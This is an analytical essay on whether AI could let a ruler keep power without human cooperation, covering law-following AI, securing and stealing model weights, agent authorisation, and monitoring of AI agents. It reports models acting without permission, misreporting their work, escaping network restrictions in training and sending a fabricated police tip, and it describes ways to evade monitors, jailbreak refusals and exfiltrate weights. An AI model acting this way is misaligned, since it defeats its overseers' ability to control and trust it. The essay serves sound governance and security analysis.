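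Holding power takes more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions Ghana, where dissatisfaction with a military government spread so widely that the officers handed power back to a more democratic one. He says that soldiers belong to the society they govern, and that the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation. He expects sufficiently powerful AI to change this by replacing the people who will not cooperate. That would require automating most of the work in an economy, which is far more than automating a few battalions.

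Even partial automation could help a ruler already in office by reducing his need for men from outside his own community. By Quinlivan's figures, Syria's Alawites could supply 13.7 young men per thousand people when the state might need 20. Machines that did a third of the work would have reduced that need to about 13.3, so Asad could in principle have filled every remaining post with Alawites, though he would still have depended on people who could refuse.

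### Machines that would refuse

The first objection is that developers may not build AI agents that will break the law for their principals. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government to obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, and to refuse illegal orders even from their principals. They argue that programmers no longer need to translate each law into code, as older proposals assumed, because current models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. They would bar agents from certain government jobs unless the agents were demonstrably law-following, much as the law already bars some people with criminal records.

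The proposal is still mostly a research programme. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines its legal foundations and technical feasibility.

At least one developer already trains its models with something similar in mind. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and they write that the document plays a crucial role in training. In a passage on seizures of power, quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, they compare Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. They ask Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately,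 even if the request comes from Anthropic.

A ruler who acquired a model that refuses certain orders, along with its key, could stop anyone else from using it, but the model would still refuse those orders. If developers could make the refusals robust, this might be a better safeguard than human conscience, because a ruler can usually find some soldiers who will shoot, whereas every copy of the model would refuse.

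A ruler whose model is built to follow the law would have several ways around that constraint. The simplest is to obtain a different model. O'Keefe and colleagues say that loyal agents are not guaranteed to follow the law by default, and that every built-in legal constraint makes an agent less useful for its principal's goals. They therefore expect healthy demand for AI henchmen, loyal agents that will break the law for their principals, if anyone sells them. A law against using henchmen in government restrains a ruler only while he obeys it or someone else can enforce it against him. He could also try to have a model retrained, but whether he can depends on the people who decide what it is trained to obey.

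A ruler might not need to break any law to make military robots obey him. Forethought imagines a military that buys robots in a hurry during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that existing American law might allow the armed forces to program robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief's instructions. A leader who takes over a state from within also often changes the law by packing the courts and the legislature with supporters. A machine that strictly follows the law would then enforce his new laws, whereas a human official might still refuse on grounds of conscience.

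A law-following machine must also decide what the law is, and law-following would matter most in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about the law. Today's military AI systems follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping their use legal. Forethought expects people to be reluctant to let weapons judge whether an order is lawful. Commanders have a legitimate reason to be reluctant, because a weapon that might refuse an unlawful order might also refuse a lawful one in battle, so the always/never dilemma applies to trained dispositions as well as to locks.

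Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* nevertheless argues that such rules are worth having even if a determined leader could remove them. Many people who would seize power if the opportunity arose would not work for years to create it. A ruler who first has to have the refusals removed from his AI systems must also reveal his plans to whoever does the work. This seems right as an argument that refusals make a coup less likely, but it gives little reassurance about a ruler who has already decided to attempt one.

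### Whether trained obedience can be relied on

Training can also fail to produce the intended behaviour. Forethought gives three reasons why a model might help with a coup despite rules against it. The written rules might not cover the situation, the training might instil them badly, or it might be fundamentally difficult to make a model robust against people trying to fool it, as it was when the report appeared in 2025. Military leaders might use AI to help write justifications that get past a model's refusals. A plot can also consist of tasks that look innocent one at a time. For example, someone looking for weaknesses in a government's computers might intend either to fix them or to exploit them.

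The ruler would face all three problems too. His instructions might not cover the situation, and training a model to be loyal might work no better than training it to respect the law. If someone can talk a model out of refusing with a clever argument, the ruler's rivals might be able to talk it out of its loyalty the same way, and they would have good reason to try.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission. It also used outside tools when that was unsafe and did not accurately report what it had and had not done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

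The model did too much rather than refusing, which for a ruler is also a failure of obedience, since he needs his machines to do what he orders and nothing else. He also needs to know what they did. A dictator's officers often lie to him, but he can ask several of them and compare their answers. Comparing answers is less useful if the machines are all copies of the same model.

The tests also suggest why the problem may be hard to remove. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before a task was finished, a tendency OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. Training has to make the agent persist through some obstacles but stop at those meant to restrain it.

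Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra are limited evidence. They concerned a commercial product for office work and programming, and the company caught the problem before release and plans to investigate it. A later model may well be more obedient. But Astra was less obedient than its predecessor despite being more capable, so a ruler could not assume that obedience would improve with capability.

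A ruler would also need people to watch the machines. On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training (not GPT-6.1 Astra), meant to work offline, got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Armed robots could presumably do a great deal in that time, as soldiers can. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a hard-coded remote off-switch that does not depend on the model behaving as intended. A ruler would want one for his own protection, but whoever controlled it could also stop an operation he had ordered.

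### An order to disperse a crowd

Suppose a president has lost an election and will not leave office. Several thousand people are occupying the square outside his palace, and he orders a unit to clear it, with gunfire if necessary. Who can refuse the order depends on the kind of unit he sends.

Suppose a hundred soldiers have rifles that fire only after the president sends a code. Once he sends it, the lock has no bearing on whether they obey. Soldiers can refuse to shoot or can shoot over people's heads, the commander can delay until dark by repeatedly asking for written confirmation, and the drivers can fail to turn up. They all know that the president may be gone in a month and that they could then stand trial. They are also watching each other, so a few open refusals might be enough to change what everyone expects. Davidson says on AXRP that American military personnel are strongly opposed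 to breaking the law, and that President Trump ran into friction with the military when he wanted its help in deterring protests.

The soldiers could not fire on their own initiative until they received the code, which lets them fire on the palace as well as the crowd.

If the president sends twenty soldiers and eighty armed robots to clear a square, the soldiers' power to stop the shooting depends on their job. If a soldier has to approve every shot, the twenty can stop the shooting as completely as a hundred soldiers could, although it is easier to find twenty who won't want to. If the robots choose their own targets and the soldiers only transport, charge and repair them, the soldiers can still refuse, but their refusal takes longer to have an effect. The drivers have to refuse before they deliver the robots. A mechanic's refusal doesn't stop a robot that is already working, though it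 may matter once the robot needs repair. If clearing the square takes an hour, the repair crew's refusal comes too late to protect the crowd, but it could still determine whether the president can occupy the capital for a month.

The soldiers may also not know what they are being asked to do. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that government AI agents might issue commands to human soldiers and police. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacist will withhold a prisoner's medicine. O'Keefe and colleagues ask what would happen if the warden were an AI. The pharmacist would carry out an order that he or she might have refused after learning its purpose. Similarly, a system that organised the president's operation could tell the drivers that they were taking the robots to a flood.

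An absolute rule against AI weapons firing on a country's own citizens would change this case more than any lock. Forethought suggests this rule as a speculative idea in an appendix to its report. It would leave human soldiers solely responsible for dealing with an uprising, so the president would again have to ask a hundred soldiers. The rule would hold only if he could not remove it from the machines, and if they applied it correctly to a crowd of citizens he described as foreign invaders.

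In a fully automated unit, the president sends a hundred robots, which other machines transport, charge and repair, so no human in the unit can refuse. If the robots run a model trained to refuse unlawful violence, and the training works, they will all stay where they are. If the model is loyal to him and works as intended, the first premise is true in that square. But the robots might still chase people into the side streets and report that they did not, with no officer present to tell him otherwise.

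People outside the unit could still act. Other regiments might intervene, unless the ruler has locked their weapons too. Workers might strike. Forethought warns that AI could make strikes ineffective by replacing the strikers, but that would take far more automation than one unit of robots. The engineers who trained the model and the workers who built the robots could also have refused, but only months or years earlier, before the crowd gathered in the square.

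## What a lock is worth when a model can be copied

A president with a hundred obedient robots is much less secure if a rival general can run the same model. The argument's second premise is that nobody can use the system, or a copy of it, to any significant effect without authorisation, which would rule this out. But while a stolen nuclear weapon still has its lock inside, an AI model is a file, and a thief may be able to copy it without the lock.

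### Bombs and files

A warhead contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make, so most people who wanted a warhead would have to take an existing one, along with its lock. Ukraine's officers took over Soviet weapons but lacked the codes. The owner can also count his warheads and notice if one is missing.

Copying model weights takes few resources and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). It would fit on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about 21 minutes.

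A thief needs the key to use a copy of a model's weights only if they were encrypted when he copied them. Changing the key afterwards protects the copies the owner still controls, but not the thief's.

In a 2024 report on protecting weights, the American research organisation RAND warned that a thief would gain "direct access to the crown jewels" of a developer's work and could use them himself. The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND also defines five levels of security, ranging from one that keeps out only amateurs to one meant to withstand a state that has made the developer a priority target.

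### How to lock a model

Encrypting a stored model is easy, but keeping it encrypted while it runs is harder, because the computer normally has to do arithmetic with the actual weights. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, they are not yet fast enough for large models. The weights must therefore be unencrypted somewhere whenever the model is running.

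The guide's solution is to decrypt them only inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's own operating system cannot read. The process has six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights with a file key, then encrypts the file key with a master key. The master key stays in a key service, a computer that uses keys on request but does not reveal them. It may keep them in a tamper-resistant hardware module.
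2. The developer puts the encrypted weights and the encrypted file key in ordinary storage.
3. The computer that will run the model starts an enclave, and its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software inside. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the fingerprint and a public key made for this occasion. The enclave sends the report to the key service, along with the encrypted file key.
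5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those its owner has approved. If they match, it decrypts the file key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back, so that only that enclave can read it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.

Large models run on specialised chips called accelerators, which are separate from the main processor. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, can act as enclaves themselves. In the strictest arrangement, only the accelerator can obtain the file key, and the rest of the computer passes along data it cannot read.

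A ruler who controlled the key service could decide which software received the file key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. Governments handle PAL codes similarly, releasing them when they want crews to arm a weapon. But disconnecting the service does not stop a machine that has already decrypted the weights, just as withdrawing a PAL code would not lock a bomb that a crew had already armed.

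### Where the usable copies are

The design reduces the number of places that hold plain weights, but some remain:

| Place | Form of the weights | Who might obtain a usable copy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's computers, during and after training | Plain | Staff with access, and anyone who breaks in |
| Backups made before encryption | Plain | Whoever keeps the backups |
| Ordinary storage | Encrypted | Nobody without the file key |
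| The key service | None, but it can unlock them | Anyone who can change its rules, and possibly the company that hosts it |
| The enclave, while the model runs | Plain | Whoever writes or builds its software, and people able to attack the hardware |

A thief can exploit most of these weak points without breaking a cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's account at the cloud company that stores the weights and runs the key service. The attacker finds the encrypted file, edits the rules to give himself permission to decrypt it, and has the service decrypt it, so a longer key would not stop him.

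The owner can prevent this by running the key service on his own machines or inside the enclave, though both are hard to do. RAND's two highest security levels require the key to be generated and kept inside the enclave. The owner must also revoke permission for any version of the enclave software found to have a flaw. Otherwise an attacker can start that version, present its genuine fingerprint, receive the file key and use the flaw to read the weights.

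The plain copy that exists before encryption is harder to deal with. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that develop them, where some employees have privileged access. A developer can destroy the plain weights after encrypting them, or train the model inside an enclave so that even its own staff never see the weights. If the developer destroys them, the ruler has to take somebody's word that no other copy exists, because nobody can prove it.

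Anthropic recommends that no employee have permanent access to critical machines, and that anyone who needs access must ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason. Requiring two people for any access stops an engineer from stealing the weights alone, but two engineers could still steal them together.

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on the kind of hardware enclaves depend on. Support for enclaves is also uneven. elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Google's accelerators did not yet support them, although Anthropic trains and runs models on Google's chips as well as Nvidia's and Amazon's. It adds that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

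Developers seem to have been some way from building the full design when these sources appeared. Anthropic said that it was still "researching and building" the technology when it published the guide with Pattern Labs. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were between RAND's second and third levels, with a few perhaps starting on the fourth. He stressed that this was his own estimate, since companies do not publish their levels. In *Securing AI from exfiltration*, multipliercg reports that a task force is trying to turn the fifth level into a standard that companies can adopt.

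The third level is roughly what a company needs against organised criminals and dishonest employees. A ruler who fears a coup needs more, because his most likely enemies include his own intelligence chiefs and generals. They can attack computers with a state's resources, and they may already command the data centre's guards.

### Stealing the locked file

A thief with only the encrypted weights might keep them until he can decrypt them, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". He could be waiting for a mathematical discovery, a powerful quantum computer or a dishonest employee at the key service.

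In November 2026, Anthropic published a result that shows how such a discovery might begin. An unreleased version of its model Claude had found a new theoretical way for quantum computers to attack two cryptographic standards designed to resist them. One, ML-KEM, protects keys in transit, so breaking it could expose a file key that a thief had recorded on its way to an enclave. The other, ML-DSA, is for digital signatures, so breaking it could let someone forge a ruler's orders.

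Martin (2026) writes in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the papers pose no immediate threat to existing cryptography. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic said the new method is far slower than existing ones for keys of the size people actually use. But it also said the result lowers its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics behind both standards, and it advised people to use systems in which they can quickly replace a flawed cryptographic method.

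Replacing the method would protect future orders and future copies, but not a file that a thief already has. Stolen weights, however, lose value faster than most secrets. Martin notes that some data collected today could still do damage if someone decrypted it in ten years. A ten-year-old model would probably be too weak to matter as a tool, though it might reveal weaknesses in any machines still running it.

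### What a rival can do with a plain copy

A rival with a plain copy of a model first needs computers that can run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more accelerators in its configuration for serving Kimi K3. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, call for a machine with at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and several such machines if many people will use the model. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have a copy can't run it. A stolen copy is therefore useless to a colonel who has only ordinary laptops, but it may be all that an interior minister with a data centre needs.

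The rival also needs information that is not in the weights, such as where the loyal regiments are today. He needs credentials, such as passwords and keys, to act through the government's networks. To use force, he needs machines or people that obey him.

A model trained to be loyal to the ruler might at first refuse to help a thief, but anyone with the unencrypted weights and enough computing power can train it further to try to remove that loyalty. The thief could also feed the model false information so that it mistook him for the ruler.

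Even if the rival never uses his copy to run anything, he can try millions of messages on it to find one that makes the model disobey, then send that message to the ruler's robots. A limit on wrong guesses protects a PAL's short code, but it would not protect the robots in the same way, because the rival could make all his failed attempts on the copy.

### Locking what the model commands

Encrypting a model's weights is a lock on possession, meant to keep other people from having a working model. A ruler could also, or instead, put a lock on command by building it into the things a model acts through, such as drones, government networks and payment systems. A drone with this lock would ignore any order without the ruler's signature. Each order would also need a serial number or an expiry time, so that a rival could not record a genuine order to fire and send it again the next day.

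The lock on command resembles a PAL much more closely. A PAL is inside the bomb itself. People can still copy the bomb's plans or learn to fly the bomber, but neither is any use without a bomb that will explode. A rival who has copied the ruler's model but cannot sign orders is like a trained crew without the code, because the copy does not give him control of any drones.

A lock on command also lets the ruler undo some of the damage after a theft. If someone steals the password that a ministry uses to make payments, the bank can cancel it, which makes it useless to the thief. Cancelling a key stored in ten thousand drones takes longer, because someone has to update them all, but it is possible in principle. If plain weights are stolen, the ruler has no equivalent way to make the thief's copy useless.

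But a lock on command cannot control what a model does by thinking and writing. A rival could use his copy to plan a coup, write propaganda or find out which officers are discontented, all without the ruler's machines. Forethought also describes a plotter using AI with strong hacking abilities to seize control of robots that the state's military has already deployed. A copy of the ruler's model might be the best available tool for breaking the locks on his drones, so the lock on command is safer if the lock on possession also works.

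The rival may also have machines of his own. If the ruler's drones accept commands only from him but the army still has unlocked tanks, a stolen model could help the army use its tanks better. To get the protection that nuclear governments have, the ruler would need to control something that rivals cannot copy. For AI, the nearest equivalents of plutonium are accelerators and weapons, which are physical objects that he can count, guard and fit with locks.

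The second premise is thus fairly plausible for what the ruler's own machines can be made to do, provided their locks withstand attack by capable AI. It is much less plausible for the model itself, because one unencrypted copy is enough to defeat the lock on possession. The weak claim may still hold, since perhaps only a few hundred engineers and administrators could leak a model, far fewer than the tens of thousands of soldiers the machines might replace. But after a single leak, the ruler would again have to worry about every official with a data centre.

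### Models that anyone can download

A rival may not need to steal anything, because many companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. The second premise, as worded, covers only the ruler's system and copies of it, so it could be true even if a rival used a different model that was nearly as good. Such a model would still defeat the purpose of the lock.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures AI progress with an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported on its *Open-weight models* page that since January the best open-weight models had been, on average, four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

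Later figures are similar. In September, Mozilla estimated the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measured it on 3 December by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Several major open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out, with no obvious trend.

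These averages probably understate a ruler's lead in the abilities that matter most in a coup. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in computer attack and defence. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which a ruler might be able to use. A rival without a large data centre would be even further behind. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one accelerator scored 23 points below.

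How much a lag of several months matters depends on the task. Writing a convincing broadcast or organising the movement of a few battalions may require only a certain level of ability, and once open models reach it, the ruler's better model gives him little protection. The research firm RedMonk makes a similar point about business use, according to the Japanese article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* in @IT. RedMonk thinks businesses only need a model that is good enough, and that open-weight models had reached that level by July 2026 at the latest.

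The article also describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, responded to a cyberattack. It asked closed models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Hugging Face was defending itself, but a plotter whom the ruler's model refused could also switch to an open-weight model.

Hacking may be different, because the side with the better model could find a flaw before the other side repairs it. A few months' lead might then be enough to keep the ruler's drones safe from a rival's open-weight model. If AI progress became much faster, the same lead would give a larger advantage.

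A ruler could ban open-weight models but would struggle to enforce the ban on files people had already downloaded. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the United States government hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models. According to @IT, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models by the end of that week. The government had also accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and encrypting weights does not prevent it, because anyone allowed to use a model can collect its answers.

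A well-funded rival could also train his own model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, explain that developers can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but that the know-how for making a good model is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. If that continued, a rival could match today's model in four years with one sixty-fourth of the computing power, though the ruler would probably have a better model by then.

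### How copying helps the ruler

The ruler can make copies too, and if he keeps encrypted weights in a dozen cities, an enemy who bombs one data centre does not destroy his model. Each spare requires only another disk, while a government with nuclear weapons has to build another warhead. Spare copies help with the always requirement, but to run one he also needs working computers in that city and a key service that has survived. If he loses the only master key, all his encrypted copies become useless. He can make spares of the key as well, but then he has more places to guard against theft.

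Copying also makes inspection easier. A ruler cannot look inside a guardsman's mind to check that he has stayed loyal since passing his loyalty test, but attested hardware lets the ruler check a robot's software against the approved fingerprint every time it starts. If the fingerprint also covers the weights, changing even one weight will change the fingerprint. The key service can withhold the file key from any robot that fails the check, without an officer having to confront it.

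A ruler who suspects a robot's software can erase it and install a fresh copy in minutes, provided that the hardware is sound. When Saddam Hussein doubted a unit, he had to find and train new men, and the old ones might resist dismissal. Reinstalling works well against tampering with individual robots but does nothing about a fault in the approved model, which the fresh copy will share. Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several providers. A ruler who followed that advice would be less exposed to a shared fault, but he would have several models to approve and several sets of weights to protect.

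Running the model in more places also increases the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each place independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking the plain weights. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 1 per cent with ten data centres, and about 63 per cent with a thousand robots that each carry the weights. Although a thief who captures one of a thousand locked warheads gets only a single warhead that is still locked, a thief who gets the plain weights out of one robot has the model that runs all of them, so a single leak is enough.

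The ruler could reduce this risk by keeping the weights in a few data centres and controlling the robots by radio. Capturing a robot would then reveal much less, but an enemy who jammed the radio link or cut the power to the data centres could stop the whole force.

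## Who gives the orders when a system is in use all day

A rival with a stolen copy of the ruler's model cannot sign orders to the ruler's drones, but the officials who direct those drones every day must be able to. The argument's third premise is that the ruler can give or check the authorisations himself. This is nearly true of nuclear weapons, because they stay locked until a president orders their use, which is expected to happen once at most. An AI system that patrols streets, watches cameras or pays pensions is unlocked all the time, so control over it depends mostly on who may instruct it from hour to hour.

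### How officials and agents get their authority

Companies that use AI agents already face a version of this problem. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency that publishes technical standards, asked the public for advice on it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, how a person should delegate authority to it, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. One of the standards they consider, OAuth, works roughly like this:

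1. A person asks a central server to let an agent do something on his behalf. The server checks who he is and what he may delegate.
2. The server issues a token, a short signed message that sets out what the agent may do (its scope) and when the permission expires.
3. The agent presents the token to whatever it wants to use, such as a payment system, which checks the signature, the scope and the time.
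4. If the owner of the server stops trusting the agent or the person, he revokes the token, or waits for it to expire and issues no more.

For the gravest actions, the system can also make the agent wait until a person approves that single action.

A ruler could keep the server's signing key and issue tokens to his officials. A police chief might get one that lets him direct two hundred drones in one city until midnight. A general's authority over his troops is much harder to withdraw. In 1984 President Asad had to bring in other guard units against his brother Rifaat. Had Rifaat commanded machines, he would have lost control of them when his token expired. But Asad was ill at the time. If tokens expire daily and the ruler is in hospital, either the state stops working or a deputy renews them and thereby gains the ruler's authority.

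Short expiry times also take up a ruler's time even when he is healthy. If 500 officials hold tokens and he spends 30 seconds on each renewal, daily renewals would take him a little over four hours a day. Weekly renewals would take about 36 minutes a day, but a disloyal official might then have most of a week before his token expired. The ruler could cut him off sooner by revoking the token, provided he noticed the disloyalty and the machines checked with the server before acting. A drone out of radio contact would accept the revoked token until it expired.

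Limiting the scope of each official's token could help protect a ruler from coups. Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The recommendation is meant for democracies, but a ruler could apply it to everyone except himself. If no official could direct more than 2 per cent of the armed machines, plotters would need at least five officials to reach the 10 per cent that Davidson thinks could be enough. Armies also divide up their commands, but a colonel can persuade his men to go beyond their orders, which he could not do with a drone that checks the scope of his token.

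Most users of agents have far less control than this. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about weaknesses in how organisations deploy agents, reports that people commonly give an agent their own password, which makes it hard to tell later who did what. Others give it a long-lived key that works for anyone who finds it, and leave the key in a configuration file. Even an agent with narrow permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to widen its access.

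In October NIST published ten principles for managing AI agents' identities, which would keep their access minimal, temporary and revocable. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the agency acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. The NIST centre that runs the project, the NCCoE, says on its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* that it is still soliciting comments. ("SI" means super intelligence, the American government's new official term for AI.) A frightened ruler would probably take more care than a company in a hurry, but his ministries would still be tempted to share passwords to save time.

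Even with good tokens, an agent's work can drift from what anyone meant to authorise, as a reader pointed out in a comment under NIST's post. The agent can switch tools, hand work to another agent or find a different route to its goal while each authorisation remains valid. A disloyal official could cause this drift on purpose. The ruler therefore has to check what the machines are doing as well as who holds the tokens.

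### More decisions than one man can check

Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (Reuters, September 2026) that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Suppose a ruler has the same number of agents, each agent takes ten consequential actions a day, and the ruler can check one action every 30 seconds for ten hours a day.

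The agents then take 300,000 consequential actions a day. The ruler can check 1,200 of them, or 0.4 per cent, and checking them all would take 250 people.

Ten actions a day may be too low. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made more than a thousand a day. Most were surely trivial, but if someone had to spend 30 seconds checking each one, the company would need about 27,000 checkers, almost one per agent.

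The ruler could check actions at random to look for plots. If he checks a share of 0.004 of all actions, the chance that he checks none of the *m* actions in a plot is about (1 − 0.004)*ᵐ*. That is 0.67 for a plot of 100 actions and 0.13 for one of 500. A one-in-three chance of discovery might deter many plotters, given how severely rulers punish them. But these figures assume that he recognises every plotter's action he checks. If he recognises only half of them, the chances that he misses the plot rise to 0.82 and 0.37. He also has to find the action early enough to stop the rest.

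If the ruler knows which actions are dangerous, he does better to check those than to check at random. If only 1,000 of the 300,000 involve weapons, he can check them all in a little over eight hours. So the third premise can hold for a small class of grave actions, much as it does for nuclear weapons, though he would have little time for anything else. Plotters would respond by doing as much as possible outside that class, through staff transfers, payments and repairs.

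The ruler would also get tired. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking. Hackers already exploit it by sending someone login requests until he accepts one. An official who wanted the ruler to approve one bad order could first have his agents send the ruler hundreds of harmless ones. Nguyen (2026), the head of the Boston Global Forum, adds in *Who May Command?*, an essay on authority over AI, that an approver may not understand the plan, or may be given the choice only after the action has begun.

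### Human approvers

If the ruler hires 250 people to check the actions, he has to trust them as operators, since any of them could refuse a valid request or approve a rival's. If each of them has two days off a week, he needs 350. That is still little more than 1 per cent of the workforce if each agent replaces one person, so the weak claim still holds by a wide margin.

Dividing the work among many people also makes it hard to bribe enough of them. Suppose 250 approvers are on duty and a computer hands out requests at random. Even if plotters bribed 225 of them, the chance that all 100 actions of a plot would go to bribed approvers would be about 1 in 38,000. But an honest approver might not recognise the plot. An order to move six drones from one depot to another looks the same whether the purpose is maintenance or a coup. Plotters would also do better to bribe whoever runs the computer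 that hands out the requests.

If all 250 approvers stay at home, no consequential action gets approved anywhere in the state. The 30,000 clerks they replaced had less of this power, because they would have found it much harder to agree on a strike than 250 people who work in the same building.

Approvers are also slow, which will tempt a ruler to do without them. Anthropic has found that human code review is now the bottleneck in its own work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A government in a crisis would feel the same pressure and might drop the approvals just when a coup was most likely.

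### Fixed rules

Rules can cover all 300,000 actions without taking up anyone's attention. The security blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends putting a "security box" outside the agent. Everything the agent sends or receives passes through the box, which applies its limits deterministically, so the same request always gets the same answer. A ruler might use one to keep armed drones at least two kilometres from his palace or to block large payments without his signature. Someone might use clever arguments to persuade a model to act against its training, but those arguments would have no effect on the box.

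But someone has to write the rules. The ruler could read and sign ten pages himself, but rules detailed enough to run a police force would be far longer, and he would have to trust the people who drafted them. A person or a program also has to interpret the rules. If patrols may use force against an armed gang, for example, the interpreter must decide whether the men outside the ministry are a gang or the ruler's own guards. The rules also need exceptions for emergencies, and an official who can declare an emergency can bypass the other rules.

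A rule that checks each action separately will miss a plot made up of permitted actions. One remedy is to permit less, but Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can give an agent only the permissions it needs when its tasks are not fully predictable. Tighter limits leave less room for misuse but make the agent stop more often to ask for more authority.

People without authority can also exploit an agent that has it, in what security engineers call a confused deputy attack. For example, a clerk who has no power over patrols might file a false report of looting. The agent that plans patrols would read the report and move the patrols, using its own valid token. Biometric Update says that preventing this requires combining several of NIST's principles, including limits on delegation and on each agent's permissions.

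### A supervising AI

The ruler could have another AI system check the agents. AWS expects that specialised agents may replace some of the fixed limits over time, and Anthropic already relies on automated supervision. According to Mint, an online monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

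A ruler who spent ten minutes on each case could read 50 cases a week in a little over eight hours. This is the best evidence for the third premise, because it suggests that one man could supervise 30,000 agents and still have most of his week free.

The figures include only the actions the monitor stopped, so they don't show how many it missed. They also come from the company, whose agents were doing research, not working for officials who were trying to evade the monitor. An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and nobody detected it for 72 days, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. Whether or not this monitor covered that model, a ruler who learned of an action 72 days later might already have lost power.

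A ruler who relies on a supervising AI also relies on the people who run it. They choose what it treats as suspicious and how it ranks cases. If the ruler sees only the 50 highest-ranked of 100,000 flagged transcripts each week, someone who can move a case from fiftieth place to fifty-first can hide it from him. Nguyen, who is worried about citizens' freedom, asks who would control the monitoring system, the audit logs and the off-switch, and argues that no single authority should. A ruler would want to be that single authority, but the people running the supervising AI would be better placed to take that role.

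The ruler could test the AI supervisor by staging sham plots and checking whether it reports them. This would expose a careless supervisor, but not one with a secret loyalty, which might report every plot except its real master's. Adding a second supervisor from a different developer would make corruption harder, but people would have to maintain that one too. However many supervisors he adds, he must either leave the last one unchecked or rely on someone to check it.

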